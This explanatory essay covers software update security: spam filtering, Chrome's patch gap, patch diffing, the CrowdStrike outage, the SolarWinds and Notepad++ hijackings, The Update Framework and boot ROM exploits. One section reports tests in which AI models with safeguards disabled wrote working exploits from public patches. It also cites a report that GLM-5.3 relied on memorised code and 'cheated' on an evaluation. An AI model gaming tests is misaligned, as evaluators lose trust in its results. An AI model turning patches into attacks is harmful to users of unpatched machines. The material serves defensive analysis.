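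Holding suspicious mail for longer can also cause problems. Gmail delayed fewer than 0.05 percent of messages for closer analysis when ITPro reported on it. An accident in January 2026 gave some idea of what longer delays would do. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) explains that a brief fault caused so many repeated requests that they overloaded the spam-checking systems for almost five hours. TechSpot reported that some messages arrived more than ten minutes late, after the one-time login codes in them had expired. Gmail delivered many messages unchecked, with a warning banner. Automated monitoring had alerted engineers within ten minutes, but because the filter is central, its failure affected many people at once.

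Antivirus companies have even more reason for caution, because a mistaken rule can block a program somebody needs for work, and a faulty update can crash the whole computer.

### Did update speed beat spam?

Hearn wrote in 2014 that Gmail had plausibly won its war on spam, at least for the time being. He thought speed decided many of the fights. But Gmail could also see mail sent to millions of people, and it could usually let a few spam messages through without serious harm.

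A hypothetical campaign shows how a provider benefits from both fast updates and a large number of users. A spammer sends a million messages to one provider's users at an even rate over ten hours. One recipient in a thousand reports the message immediately, and the provider starts updating its filter after 20 reports. If the update is immediate, 20,000 messages get through, compared with 320,000 if it takes three hours. A small provider whose users receive only 10,000 of the messages would get ten reports and block nothing, however fast it could update its filter.

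It is optimistic to assume, as this example does, that people report spam immediately. If the first report took 9.62 hours, as in the study by Oest and colleagues, an instant update would stop less than 4 percent of the campaign. Gmail's speed was useful because the filter didn't have to rely only on reports about the new campaign. It could often recognise a link or a sending address from other mail, and this works more often the more mail a provider handles.

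If mail were end-to-end encrypted, only the sender and recipient could read it. The provider could still change its software, but its filter couldn't examine the links in a message. Hearn expected spam filtering to fail under those conditions. He may have been too pessimistic, because WhatsApp has since encrypted its messages this way and remains usable. But WhatsApp ties accounts to phone numbers and can close them, which partly makes up for being unable to read messages.

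It also matters that a missed advert does little harm. In the invented campaign, 20,000 people receive an advert and lose a few seconds each, while the provider gets the evidence it needs to protect everyone else. Phishing does more harm. At least 7.42 percent of the identified customers who visited phishing pages in the study by Oest and colleagues later suffered a fraudulent transaction. At that rate, if 20,000 such customers visited a page before the provider reacted, about 1,500 would be defrauded. A filter that stops 98 percent of messages may make a pill seller give up, because he needs a large audience, but it may not stop a spy who needs only one person to open an attachment.

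Mail providers use the same fast-changing filters against adverts and phishing. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes the company's action against the infrastructure of Tycoon2FA, a ready-made phishing kit, but Google reported in its June 2026 advisory that phishing volumes remain high. If fast updates had been enough to beat spam, they would probably have done more against phishing. The comparison is imperfect, though, because phishing pages sit on web servers that the mail provider doesn't control, and a phisher who can empty a bank account has more reason to work on each message than an advertiser does.

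## Browser auto-update and what a patch reveals

Google can change a Gmail filter on its own computers, but a Chrome fix has to be installed on other people's computers, and anyone who receives it can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version. Browser makers have become much better at delivering fixes, but what the fixes reveal has become a bigger problem because AI models can now do much of the work of turning a patch into an attack.

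### How a silent update works

To update, a browser has to detect a new version, download it, install it and start running it. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, describe how Chrome did this without involving the user. An updater program, which ran even when the browser was closed, checked Google's servers for a new version every five hours. It downloaded and installed any new version in the background, and that version ran the next time the user started the browser. An updater also has to check the maker's digital signature on the files, as a console does with a game.

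Checking for updates every five hours adds an average delay of two and a half hours. Google could also slow a release to limit the load on its servers, by notifying each computer of the new version only with a certain probability at each check. If that probability were 25 percent (an invented figure), computers would learn of the update after 17.5 hours on average. Waiting for a restart could take much longer. Chrome did not ask users to restart in 2009, so somebody who never closed the browser could run the old version for weeks with the new one already on the disk.

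Other browsers required more effort from users. Firefox downloaded updates by default but needed a click and a restart to install them. Apple delivered Safari updates with operating system updates. Opera checked for updates once a week and sent users to a download page to reinstall the browser, which took about ten decisions.

Duebendorfer and Frei compared the results using the logs of Google's web servers. Browsers send their name and version number with each page request. They used a cookie (an identifier that a website stores in the browser) to count each browser only once a day, and followed each new version for 21 days. The table shows the best recent release of each browser.

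| Browser | How users got the update | Share on the new version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Silently, at the next restart | 97% |
| Firefox | One click, then a restart | 85% |
| Safari | Through Apple's system updates | 53% |
| Opera | By reinstalling the browser | 24% |

These shares count only people who already had the same major version, so somebody still on Firefox 2 does not lower the figure for Firefox 3. Internet Explorer is missing because it reported only its major version. Dark Reading's *Google Chrome Update Scheme Beats Firefox, Safari, Opera* raised possible bias because Duebendorfer worked at Google, but did not dismiss the findings. The four browsers also had different users. Chrome had left its trial phase only in December 2008, and people who adopt a new browser that early may look after their computers unusually well.

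That is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 97 versus 24 percent. Within Safari alone, the share of users on the new version after three weeks fell from 53 percent to at most 33 percent when Apple began requiring a recent version of its operating system.

Firefox was slightly ahead of Chrome for the first few days after a release, probably because its prompt got people to restart. In the exposure formula, prompting seems to have shortened the average wait (m) among people who were willing to update, while silent installation reduced the share who never updated (u). A browser can do both, and Duebendorfer and Frei suggested that Chrome add a gentle reminder.

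Chrome has since added a reminder, but users can still ignore it. Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023) explains that if a user selects "Not now", the update waits for the next restart. Chrome then reopens ordinary tabs but not private Incognito ones, which gives some people a reason to delay restarting. Google was then testing a more noticeable reminder on 1 percent of users.

### What a patch gives away

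Patch diffing means comparing a program before and after a fix. Most of the program stays the same, so the differences lead an attacker to the flaw. This works even if the maker keeps the source code (the text that programmers write) secret, because tools can compare the compiled programs people install, though interpreting the results takes more skill.

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of this work. Their starting point was that programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check that rejects dangerous input. An input that fails the new check will probably do damage in the old version, which lacks it.

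The paper's main example is a program that takes a number from the user, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that many bytes of memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so a total of 4,294,967,296 wraps round to zero. If the user enters 4,294,967,294, the program reserves no memory, and may crash or let an attacker take control when it tries to use the memory it should have reserved. The patch adds a line that checks whether the total is larger than the input. Only three of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs fail this check. An attacker who tried numbers at random would be very unlikely to find one, but an attacker who had seen the new line could quickly work out all three.

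For real programs, Brumley and colleagues used an existing comparison tool to list the checks that the patch added. Their system then derived a formula for the inputs that would reach a given check and fail it. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, found such an input, and the system ran the old program on it to see if anything unsafe happened. This test removed false leads, since a new version may contain a condition that looks different but means the same thing. The method worked on five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds.

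The system worked only for flaws that programmers had fixed by adding a check. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the system did not produce working exploits. Getting from a patch to a usable attack takes many steps, and the system automated one of them. This is a fair criticism of the paper's title, because the paper counts any input that violates a safety rule as an exploit, including inputs that only crash the program.

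Brumley and colleagues' warning about how companies distribute patches doesn't depend on full automation. They cite a measurement that it took about 24 hours for 80 percent of computers to check for a new Windows update. An attacker who received the patch in the first few minutes and needed several hours to finish the exploit by hand could still attack many computers that hadn't yet received it. The software maker could send the patch encrypted and publish the key once most computers had a copy, but this would only help people who were slow to download the patch, not those who were slow to restart.

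An operator that fixes a flaw on its own server doesn't start this kind of race, because outsiders have no old and new copies to compare. Duebendorfer and Frei noted in 2009 that most web applications did not even show users a version number. An attacker can send the same requests before and after a change and compare the responses, but only if he saved the earlier ones, and many fixes change nothing that an ordinary request would show. Even if he works out what the flaw was, it no longer exists on that server, so he can use what he learned only against somebody else who runs the same software and has not fixed it.

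### The gap between the source code and the browser

Attackers can see what Google has fixed in Chrome before the new version is released. Google builds Chrome from Chromium, an open-source project whose code anyone can read, and security fixes go into that code first. Engineers then test each fix, copy it into the version people are using (backporting), and hold it for the next scheduled release. Google calls the time between the public fix and the release the "patch gap". Even a user who restarts the browser every morning is exposed during this time, because there is no update to install yet.

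Google accepts this drawback because openness also helps it find mistakes. Volunteers who run early test versions of Chrome can report problems with a fix before it reaches everyone else.

The patch gap averaged 35 days before Google began releasing updates every two weeks in 2020, and then fell to around 15. In August 2023, starting with Chrome 116, Google moved to weekly updates and estimated that fixes would arrive 3.5 days sooner on average. The estimate follows from the schedule, because a fix that is ready at a random time waits an average of seven days for a fortnightly release and 3.5 days for a weekly one. If the earlier gap was 15 days, about eight of them went on testing and backporting, which weekly releases don't shorten, so the new gap would be around 11.5 days. When Google learns that attackers are already using a flaw, it may release an extra update ahead of schedule.

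In 2026 Google also shortened Chrome's main release cycle, which brings new features as well as fixes, from four weeks to two. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) announced the change in March, and *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) confirmed the start of the new cycle on 8 September with Chrome 153.

Halving the cycle probably narrows the patch gap less than it might seem to, because Chrome already had weekly security updates. Under the March timetable, Chrome 153 reaches general release 22 days after engineers split off its code, compared with 29 days under the old plan. Fixes that engineers backport can skip most of that wait. Mason and Ravichandran give a more practical reason for the change, which is that automated AI tools and bug reports now lead to more patches, and shorter cycles make these easier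 to manage. This is probably because, with less time between versions, the code people are using differs less from the code in which engineers wrote the fix.

### AI models that write exploits from patches

The patch gap matters less if attackers take longer than the gap to write an exploit, as they often have. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI models could reduce the time needed to write an exploit. An N-day is a flaw that has a public fix which some machines still lack. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, switched off the models' safeguards for the tests.

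The researchers first took 18 security fixes from the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Firefox is open source too, and half of these fixes were public at least 19 days before the release that contained them. The researchers gave each model the code change, the severity rating and working copies of the old and new versions, but not the confidential bug report or internet access. They removed the test that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published with the fix, because it could have shown how to trigger the flaw.

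Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, found an input that crashed only the old version for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It wrote working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. An attacker who had run it on the day the first of those fixes became public would have had an exploit about 18 days before Mozilla released the new Firefox. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, wrote two.

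These exploits went further than Brumley and colleagues' because they ran the attacker's code and read a secret file instead of only triggering the flaw. But they attacked the JavaScript component running alone. A complete browser also confines web pages to a sandbox, which limits what they can do to the rest of the computer, and an attacker usually needs another flaw to escape it. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described an exploit that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for another patched Firefox flaw. The exploit also worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's protections.

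The models could also exploit flaws without seeing the source code. Xiao and colleagues gave them 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in compiled form. Mythos Preview triggered a crash for 18 of the patched flaws and used eight to gain full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. All eight require that the attacker can already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user. For comparison, Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of a company's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

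Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are powerful, but the researchers did check each Windows exploit on a fresh machine. Their claim that a lone operator could now do this with no specialised expertise is less convincing, because experts set up the tests and no novice took part. Attackers also still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, as the researchers acknowledge.

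Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, but within months an open-weight model was getting similar results on some tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's September tests of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released in August. One test used ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to Anthropic, Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, the lead author of the 2008 paper, created the benchmark. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 percent, and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic ran the tests in isolated environments, not against live systems.

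An attacker can try more than once, so a 12 percent success rate per attempt may understate the danger. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 73 percent of the time. They probably aren't, because some flaws are easy for a model and others are beyond it, so ten attempts at a flaw that is too hard may all fail. When Xiao and colleagues ran Mythos Preview 50 times on each Firefox flaw, it found a crash every time for seven of the 18.

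Memory of training data could also make the models look more capable than they are. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports the researchers' caveat that the ExploitBench flaws are public, so models may have seen them in training. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, which had planted flaws in open-source programs, GLM-5.3 relied partly on remembered code in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that reviewers examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). An attacker working from a newly released patch can't count on the model remembering the flaw. But memory is unlikely to explain all of the results. Lee told The Decoder that Mythos Preview had reproduced a flaw that human researchers had failed to crack for over a year, and the Windows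 flaws in Anthropic's June study all dated from after the models' training data ended.

In another of Anthropic's September tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and combined it with a second known flaw into one exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. A single case is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed.

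The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation independently tested GLM-5.3 and found it more capable at cyberattacks than any other open-weight model it had examined. The model solved 9.4 percent of tasks on ExploitGym, another exploit-writing benchmark, according to IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic* (2026).

### Browsers that receive the fix later

Microsoft Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi also use Chromium, but their users get fixes on each maker's own schedule, as gHacks' *Google Chrome will get weekly security updates* points out. A flaw in Chromium may therefore remain open in another browser after Google has fixed it in Chrome, much as a flaw in Flash Player could remain in Adobe Reader.

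Suppose a fix becomes public, the browser's maker releases it G days later, and the user restarts the browser w days after that. If an attacker needs E days to write an exploit from the public fix, the user is exposed for G + w − E days, or not at all if the result is negative. The table uses a restart delay of two days and, in the last row, a browser that gets the fix ten days after Chrome. Those two figures and the attackers' speeds are invented.

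| Days from public fix to release | Exposure if the exploit takes 20 days | Exposure if the exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (Chrome before 2020) | 17 days | 36 days |
| 15 (Chrome with fortnightly updates) | None | 16 days |
| 11.5 (Chrome with weekly updates) | None | 12.5 days |
| 21.5 (another browser, ten days behind) | 3.5 days | 22.5 days |

Against the slow attacker, fortnightly updates were enough on average, and weekly updates added only a margin of safety. Against the fast one, even weekly updates leave Chrome's users exposed for most of two weeks. An attacker who cuts their time from one day to one hour gains less than another day, while each day Google takes off the gap protects users for a full day. Google says it can't tell which flaws attackers will use, so it treats every serious one as if somebody will exploit it.

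Some companies update more slowly. Chrome's Extended Stable channel releases a new major version every eight weeks, for businesses and firms that build Chromium into their own products and need more time to test each version. Google kept that interval when it shortened the main cycle, but it now recommends the two-week channel to most business users because it is the most secure. Mason and Ravichandran also say that Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave are adopting the faster cycle. This should reduce the delay for Edge and Brave users, but it won't help people who use software with an older copy of Chromium that the maker rarely updates.

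## Faulty updates and hijacked update channels

A company that can update millions of computers within an hour can also break them that quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file, and Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows computers. According to TechTarget, the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

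### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches a computer for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike tests new versions at length and releases them gradually, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sends out small files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour. As of July 2024, it did not release these files gradually, and customers could not delay them.

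CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule that the company added in February to detect misuse of named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data. The rule type had 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. For each field, a rule contained either a pattern to match or a wildcard that accepted any value. As long as the last field held a wildcard, Falcon did not try to read the missing value. One of the two rules that CrowdStrike sent on 19 July had a pattern there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value from memory that did not contain one, and crashed.

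Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, where a crash stops the whole computer instead of just one program. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies accept this risk because kernel code can observe the whole system, start before most malicious software, and resist attempts to switch it off.

CrowdStrike had tested the new rule type several times, but all 12 of its automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field, and so did the rule it used for a stress test. Four earlier releases of these rules had worked because they also had a wildcard there. A separate program checked each file before release, but it relied on the same definition of 21 fields. More checks based on that definition would not have helped, whereas running the new file on a single Windows computer probably would have. CrowdStrike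 had done this for the first rule of each type but not for every later one.

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. If all 8.5 million affected computers received it in that time, it reached an average of about 109,000 a minute. These computers made up less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

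Replacing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. Falcon loads early in startup, so a restarted computer could read the faulty file again and crash before downloading the new one. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart on a wired connection, which gets a computer online faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to repair the machine by hand and might first need the recovery key for its encrypted disk. Meanwhile, criminals sent out fake repair tools and a fake recovery manual.

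CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. More than 97 percent of Windows computers running Falcon were online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed. If, hypothetically, half of the computers had crashed, 97 percent online would mean about 6 percent of the crashed ones were still down five days after the crash.

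### Sending an update to a few machines first

CrowdStrike has since adopted staged rollout for its rule files. It sends each new file to a small group of computers, waits to see whether anything goes wrong, then sends it to larger groups. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. But everyone outside the first group has to wait for protection.

Suppose a company has a million machines to protect, and one update in a thousand crashes every machine that installs it. If the company sends each update to everyone at once, an average of 1,000 machines crash per update. If it sends the update to 1 percent of machines first and waits a day before sending it to the rest, the average falls to ten, so staging prevents 990 crashes. But the other 990,000 machines wait an extra day for protection. The table counts one break-in as ten times as bad as one crash. All the figures are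 invented.

| Chance that attackers break into an unprotected machine that day | Extra break-ins | Harm, counted in crashes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99 | Wait a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 990 | No difference |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,900 | Update everyone at once |

In the last row, staging is better again if the company waits only an hour, because attackers then break into about 41 machines, which counts as roughly 410 crashes. An hour would probably have been enough to catch CrowdStrike's error, because Falcon crashed the next time it checked the relevant kind of event. An error that appears only at the end of the month would get through with either wait, as would most errors that affect one machine in 100,000, since the first group contains only 10,000 machines.

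The averages also make updating everyone at once look safer than it is. The average is 1,000 crashes per update, but most updates cause none, and one in a thousand causes a million on the same morning, when there are far too few technicians to repair them. This is a reason to stage updates even when the two methods have similar averages.

One reason to roll out a patch quickly is that an attacker among the first 1 percent to receive it can start diffing it to find the flaw while the other 99 percent wait. Rule files like CrowdStrike's don't necessarily reveal a flaw, but an attacker may learn from them which behaviour to avoid.

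Some faulty updates cause errors that are less obvious than a crash. A new spam filter may hide legitimate mail, or an updated AI safeguard may refuse harmless requests. A staged rollout can catch these errors only if the company measures them in the first group to receive the update.

### When attackers control the update channel

CrowdStrike's faulty update was an accident, but attackers can also deliberately insert their own code into an update, which the victims' computers then install. In the best-known case, attackers used updates to Orion, network-monitoring software made by the American company SolarWinds. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

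According to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, the attackers tested whether they could add code to Orion around September 2019 and inserted a backdoor called Sunburst on 20 February 2020. SolarWinds distributed the corrupted updates between March and June. It learned of the backdoor from the security company FireEye on 12 December, 296 days after the attackers inserted it.

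The attackers controlled the automated system that turned Orion's source code into a finished program. SolarWinds found that they had not changed the stored source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Companies normally sign a program after building it, so the signature also covers any code that attackers added during the build. It confirms that the update came from the company, as the Orion update did.

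Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions. SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack* estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and on some machines the backdoor could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds has an interest in a low number, but the estimate is plausible because spies have the same reason to use a backdoor sparingly as they do a secret exploit. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* reports that the victims included nine US federal agencies.

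In 2025 attackers hijacked updates for Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers, without changing its code. They broke into a server at the company that hosted its website. When Notepad++ contacted the website for an update, the attackers could send some users the address of a malicious installer. The updater did not properly check who had made the file. The program's maintainer estimates that the compromise lasted from June to 2 December 2025, in statements reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026).

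Routine maintenance on 2 September removed the attackers from the server, but they still had passwords for the hosting company's internal services and could keep redirecting traffic. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) found malicious updates from late July to October, and two of the three infection methods it identified first appeared after the attackers lost access to the server.

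Kaspersky saw attacks on only about a dozen machines. They belonged to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT company in Vietnam, and individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia. The full number is probably higher, because this is only what one antivirus company could see. Researchers disagree about who was responsible. The security company Rapid7 blames Lotus Blossom, according to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply chain attack*, while The Hacker News' *Notepad Hacked* (2026) names Violet Typhoon. Researchers link both groups to the Chinese state.

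Notepad++ began checking the signature of each downloaded installer in December 2025. This check would have stopped the redirected downloads, because the attackers did not have the maintainer's signing key, but it would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack.

### How The Update Framework protects the channel

The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification for checking software updates. Work on it began in 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux. It is designed for cases where attackers control the download server or have stolen some of the signing keys. It divides signing between four roles to limit the damage from one stolen key.

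| Role | What its keys sign | What this guards against | Where to keep the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that updaters should trust for each role | Continued use of a stolen key | Offline |
| Targets | The fingerprint and size of each approved file | A substituted file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every list of approved files | A mixture of lists from different dates | Offline |
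| Timestamp | The fingerprint of the current snapshot | Somebody hiding a newer update | Online, for automatic signing |

Each updater comes with the root keys installed and regularly downloads the small timestamp file. If the snapshot has changed, it downloads the new snapshot, then the list of approved files, then the update itself. It checks each item against the signatures and fingerprints and stops if anything doesn't match.

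A role can require signatures from several keys, for example any three out of five. If an attacker had a 5 percent chance of stealing each key, and the thefts were independent, he would get at least three about 0.12 percent of the time. If all five keys were kept in one office, the thefts would not be independent, and the extra keys would add much less protection. The company can replace a stolen root key by publishing a new key list signed by enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. According to the specification, safe recovery is nearly impossible if attackers steal enough root keys to reach the threshold.

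Attackers can also do harm with genuine files. In a rollback attack, they offer an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw. An updater that follows TUF records the version numbers it receives and rejects lower ones. In a freeze attack, they keep serving the same old files to hide a fix from the updater. The signed files therefore carry expiry dates. If a timestamp is valid for one day, attackers can hide an update for at most a day before the updater detects a problem, though they may still be able to block the download.

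Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this constant re-signing by far the most controversial part of TUF, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. Re-signing also adds a new risk, since updaters will reject genuine updates if the company's automatic signing is broken for long enough.

Because updaters remember version numbers, attackers who briefly control the right keys could sign version 1,000,000 and cause updaters to reject the genuine version 43 as out of date. TUF handles this by having updaters discard the remembered numbers when the company replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys.

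A company that has sent out a bad update may itself want to go back to an older file. Under TUF, it can approve the old file again in a list that has a new version number. CrowdStrike similarly restored its earlier rules with a file dated later than the faulty one. Going back is harder for device makers that block old firmware.

TUF would have prevented the Notepad++ attackers from substituting their own installer, even with full control of the website. But it protects only the delivery of a file and does not check the file for malicious code or mistakes. SolarWinds' employees would probably have approved the corrupted program, and CrowdStrike's employees would probably have approved the faulty rules. Requiring three signatures helps catch such files only if the signers check different things, for example by building the program from source on separate machines and comparing the results.

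### Should one company be able to change every machine?

The case against central updating is that it makes millions of owners depend on one company's competence, honesty and security. Without central updating, CrowdStrike's mistake would have spread slowly enough for the first victims to warn the rest. A government could also order a company to send one customer a different update from everyone else's, and the Notepad++ attack shows how hard this can be to notice. The two hijackings had few known victims, but that is not very reassuring, because it was mostly a result of what the attackers wanted. An attacker who wanted to cause as much damage as possible could have used Sunburst against many more of SolarWinds' customers.

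The argument for central updates is that machines without them stay vulnerable to flaws that attackers already know about. Kenna and Cyentia found that organisations take about a month to patch half their vulnerable machines when they decide for themselves when to patch. CrowdStrike argues that its rule files have to go out quickly because attackers have become faster. The company was defending its own product, but the evidence on how quickly AI models can turn a patch into an exploit supports its argument.

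Most people are better off if their computers and phones install updates automatically and the software company releases those updates in stages over hours or a few days. They are unlikely to test updates themselves, attackers use known flaws against large numbers of them, and a browser that stops working does limited harm. If attackers are already breaking into machines on a large scale, even a release staged over a few hours may be too slow.

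The objection is stronger for a hospital or an airline, where many machines may fail together and need repair by hand. Such an organisation could try an update on spare machines first, and use different security products on its main and backup systems so that one faulty file can't stop both. It should still install urgent fixes quickly on any machine that attackers can reach from the internet.

Delaying updates protects much less against a hijacked channel than against a faulty update. A customer who had delayed every Orion update by a month would still have installed the backdoor, Sunburst, long before FireEye found it. A ministry that expects to be a target needs ways to limit what a malicious update can do, such as blocking its network-monitoring software from contacting unknown servers. SolarWinds says Sunburst could not affect customers whose copies of Orion were unable to reach the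 attackers.

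## Boot code that cannot be changed in consoles and phones

A signature check is only as reliable as the program that performs it. If an attacker could replace the updater on a phone, the replacement could accept any file. Phones and consoles therefore start checking with the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs at power-on. The chip's maker fixes this code during manufacture, and nobody, including the maker, can change it afterwards.

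### The chain of trust

Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how an iPhone starts. The boot ROM contains an Apple public key and uses it to check the signature on iBoot, the bootloader, a small program that prepares the phone and starts the operating system. iBoot then checks the operating system's kernel before running it. If iBoot fails its check, the phone does not start, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it.

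This arrangement is a chain of trust, in which each program runs only after the previous one has verified it. The boot ROM runs without being verified, so it is called the root of trust.

If Apple could update the boot ROM, an attacker who gained control of a phone might be able to update it too. He could install a version that skipped the signature check, and reinstalling the operating system would not remove it. Apple could require a signature on boot ROM updates, but other code would have to check that signature, and that code would be the new root of trust. The chain of signature checks has to start somewhere, and code that nobody can rewrite is a sensible place.

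The drawback is that the maker can't correct mistakes in the boot code. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to devices, warns that owners may have to replace devices whose root of trust is flawed. Patching the rest of the software does not solve the problem, because an attacker who controls the boot code can start altered versions of everything that loads after it.

Hackers have attacked this boot code through programming errors and keys, and by disturbing the chip while it runs. The table compares the main cases.

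| Case | Devices affected | Physical access needed? | Survives a restart? | What the maker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch, 2018 | All consoles made up to then | Yes | No | Correct new chips, ban users from online play |
| iPhone (checkm8), 2019 | iPhone 4S to iPhone X, and related devices | Yes | No | Use different chips in new models, protect user data separately |
| iPhone (usbliter8), 2026 | iPhone XR, XS and 11, second-generation SE, and related devices | Yes | No | The same |
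| PlayStation 3, 2010 | All consoles sold up to then | Somebody has to install the altered software | Yes | Update later links, change the first links in new consoles |
| PlayStation 5, 2025 (unconfirmed) | Consoles made up to then, perhaps including the Pro | Not to study the boot code | The keys alone change nothing on a console | Fix flaws in later software, put new keys in new chips |
| Xbox One, 2026 | Original 2013 model | Yes, including soldering | No | Sell models with different hardware, restrict online services |

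### Programming errors in boot code

In April 2018 a hacking group called ReSwitched disclosed a flaw in the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip inside the Nintendo Switch. Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date* notes that other devices, such as Google's Pixel C tablet, used the same chip. The flaw was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a section of memory than it can hold and overwrites whatever comes next. According to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242* (2018), an attacker must have access to the device's USB connection and restart the device in a recovery mode.

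A second group, fail0verflow, said it had found the same flaw independently. Android Authority reports that the group called its exploit "tethered", meaning somebody has to run it again each time the device starts. The exploit does not change the boot ROM, which checks signatures as usual after an ordinary restart.

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) reported that it affected hundreds of millions of devices and would be the first public exploit of this kind since the iPhone 4 in 2010. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the security coordination centre CERT/CC, explain that the attacker has to connect the phone to a computer and that restarting the phone undoes the attacker's changes.

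Apple had also limited what an attacker could get. Some iPhones have a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that checks its own software when it starts and keeps the secrets that protect the owner's data. An attacker could run his own code on such a phone, but without the owner's PIN or fingerprint he still couldn't read the information that the Secure Enclave protects. This is a serious obstacle for a thief, but not for an owner who only wants to remove Apple's restrictions, since he knows his own PIN.

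Some of the newer chips that were immune to checkm8 had a different flaw. On 18 June 2026 the security company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit that works on the A12 and A13. The Hacker News (2026) attributes it to a hardware bug in the chip's USB controller combined with a setting that left memory unprotected. The older A11 is unaffected because its USB software happens to correct the error after every message, and the A14 and later chips appear to have the right setting. Nobody had reported attacks using the exploit by the following day.

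Accounts differ on whether the effects of usbliter8 last. TechSpot states that altered firmware survives a restart, while VPNCentral's *Unpatchable usbliter8 Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* reports that the researchers' release describes the exploit as tethered, meaning it must be run again after each restart. The researchers are more likely to be right, because even if an altered file stayed in the phone's storage, the boot ROM would normally reject it at the next start.

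As with checkm8, the researchers did not break the Secure Enclave, though they warned that controlling the boot ROM opens new ways to attack it. Apple has a partial defence on phones with an A12 or later chip. When one of these phones enters the recovery mode that usbliter8 needs, the boot ROM records this where the Secure Enclave can read it, and the Secure Enclave can then limit access to the owner's data.

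All three flaws affected code that receives data over USB in a recovery mode. Makers include this mode so that owners can repair a device when the rest of its software no longer works. The boot ROM therefore has to accept data from anyone who connects a cable, before any other software is running to help protect it. A boot ROM without a recovery mode would probably be safer, but a failed update could then make a phone unusable.

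TechSpot points out that checkm8 and usbliter8 together cover every iPhone from the 4S to the 11. The iPhone 11 still receives new versions of iOS, so a fully updated phone can remain vulnerable to anyone who can plug it in.

### Why a corrected chip helps only new devices

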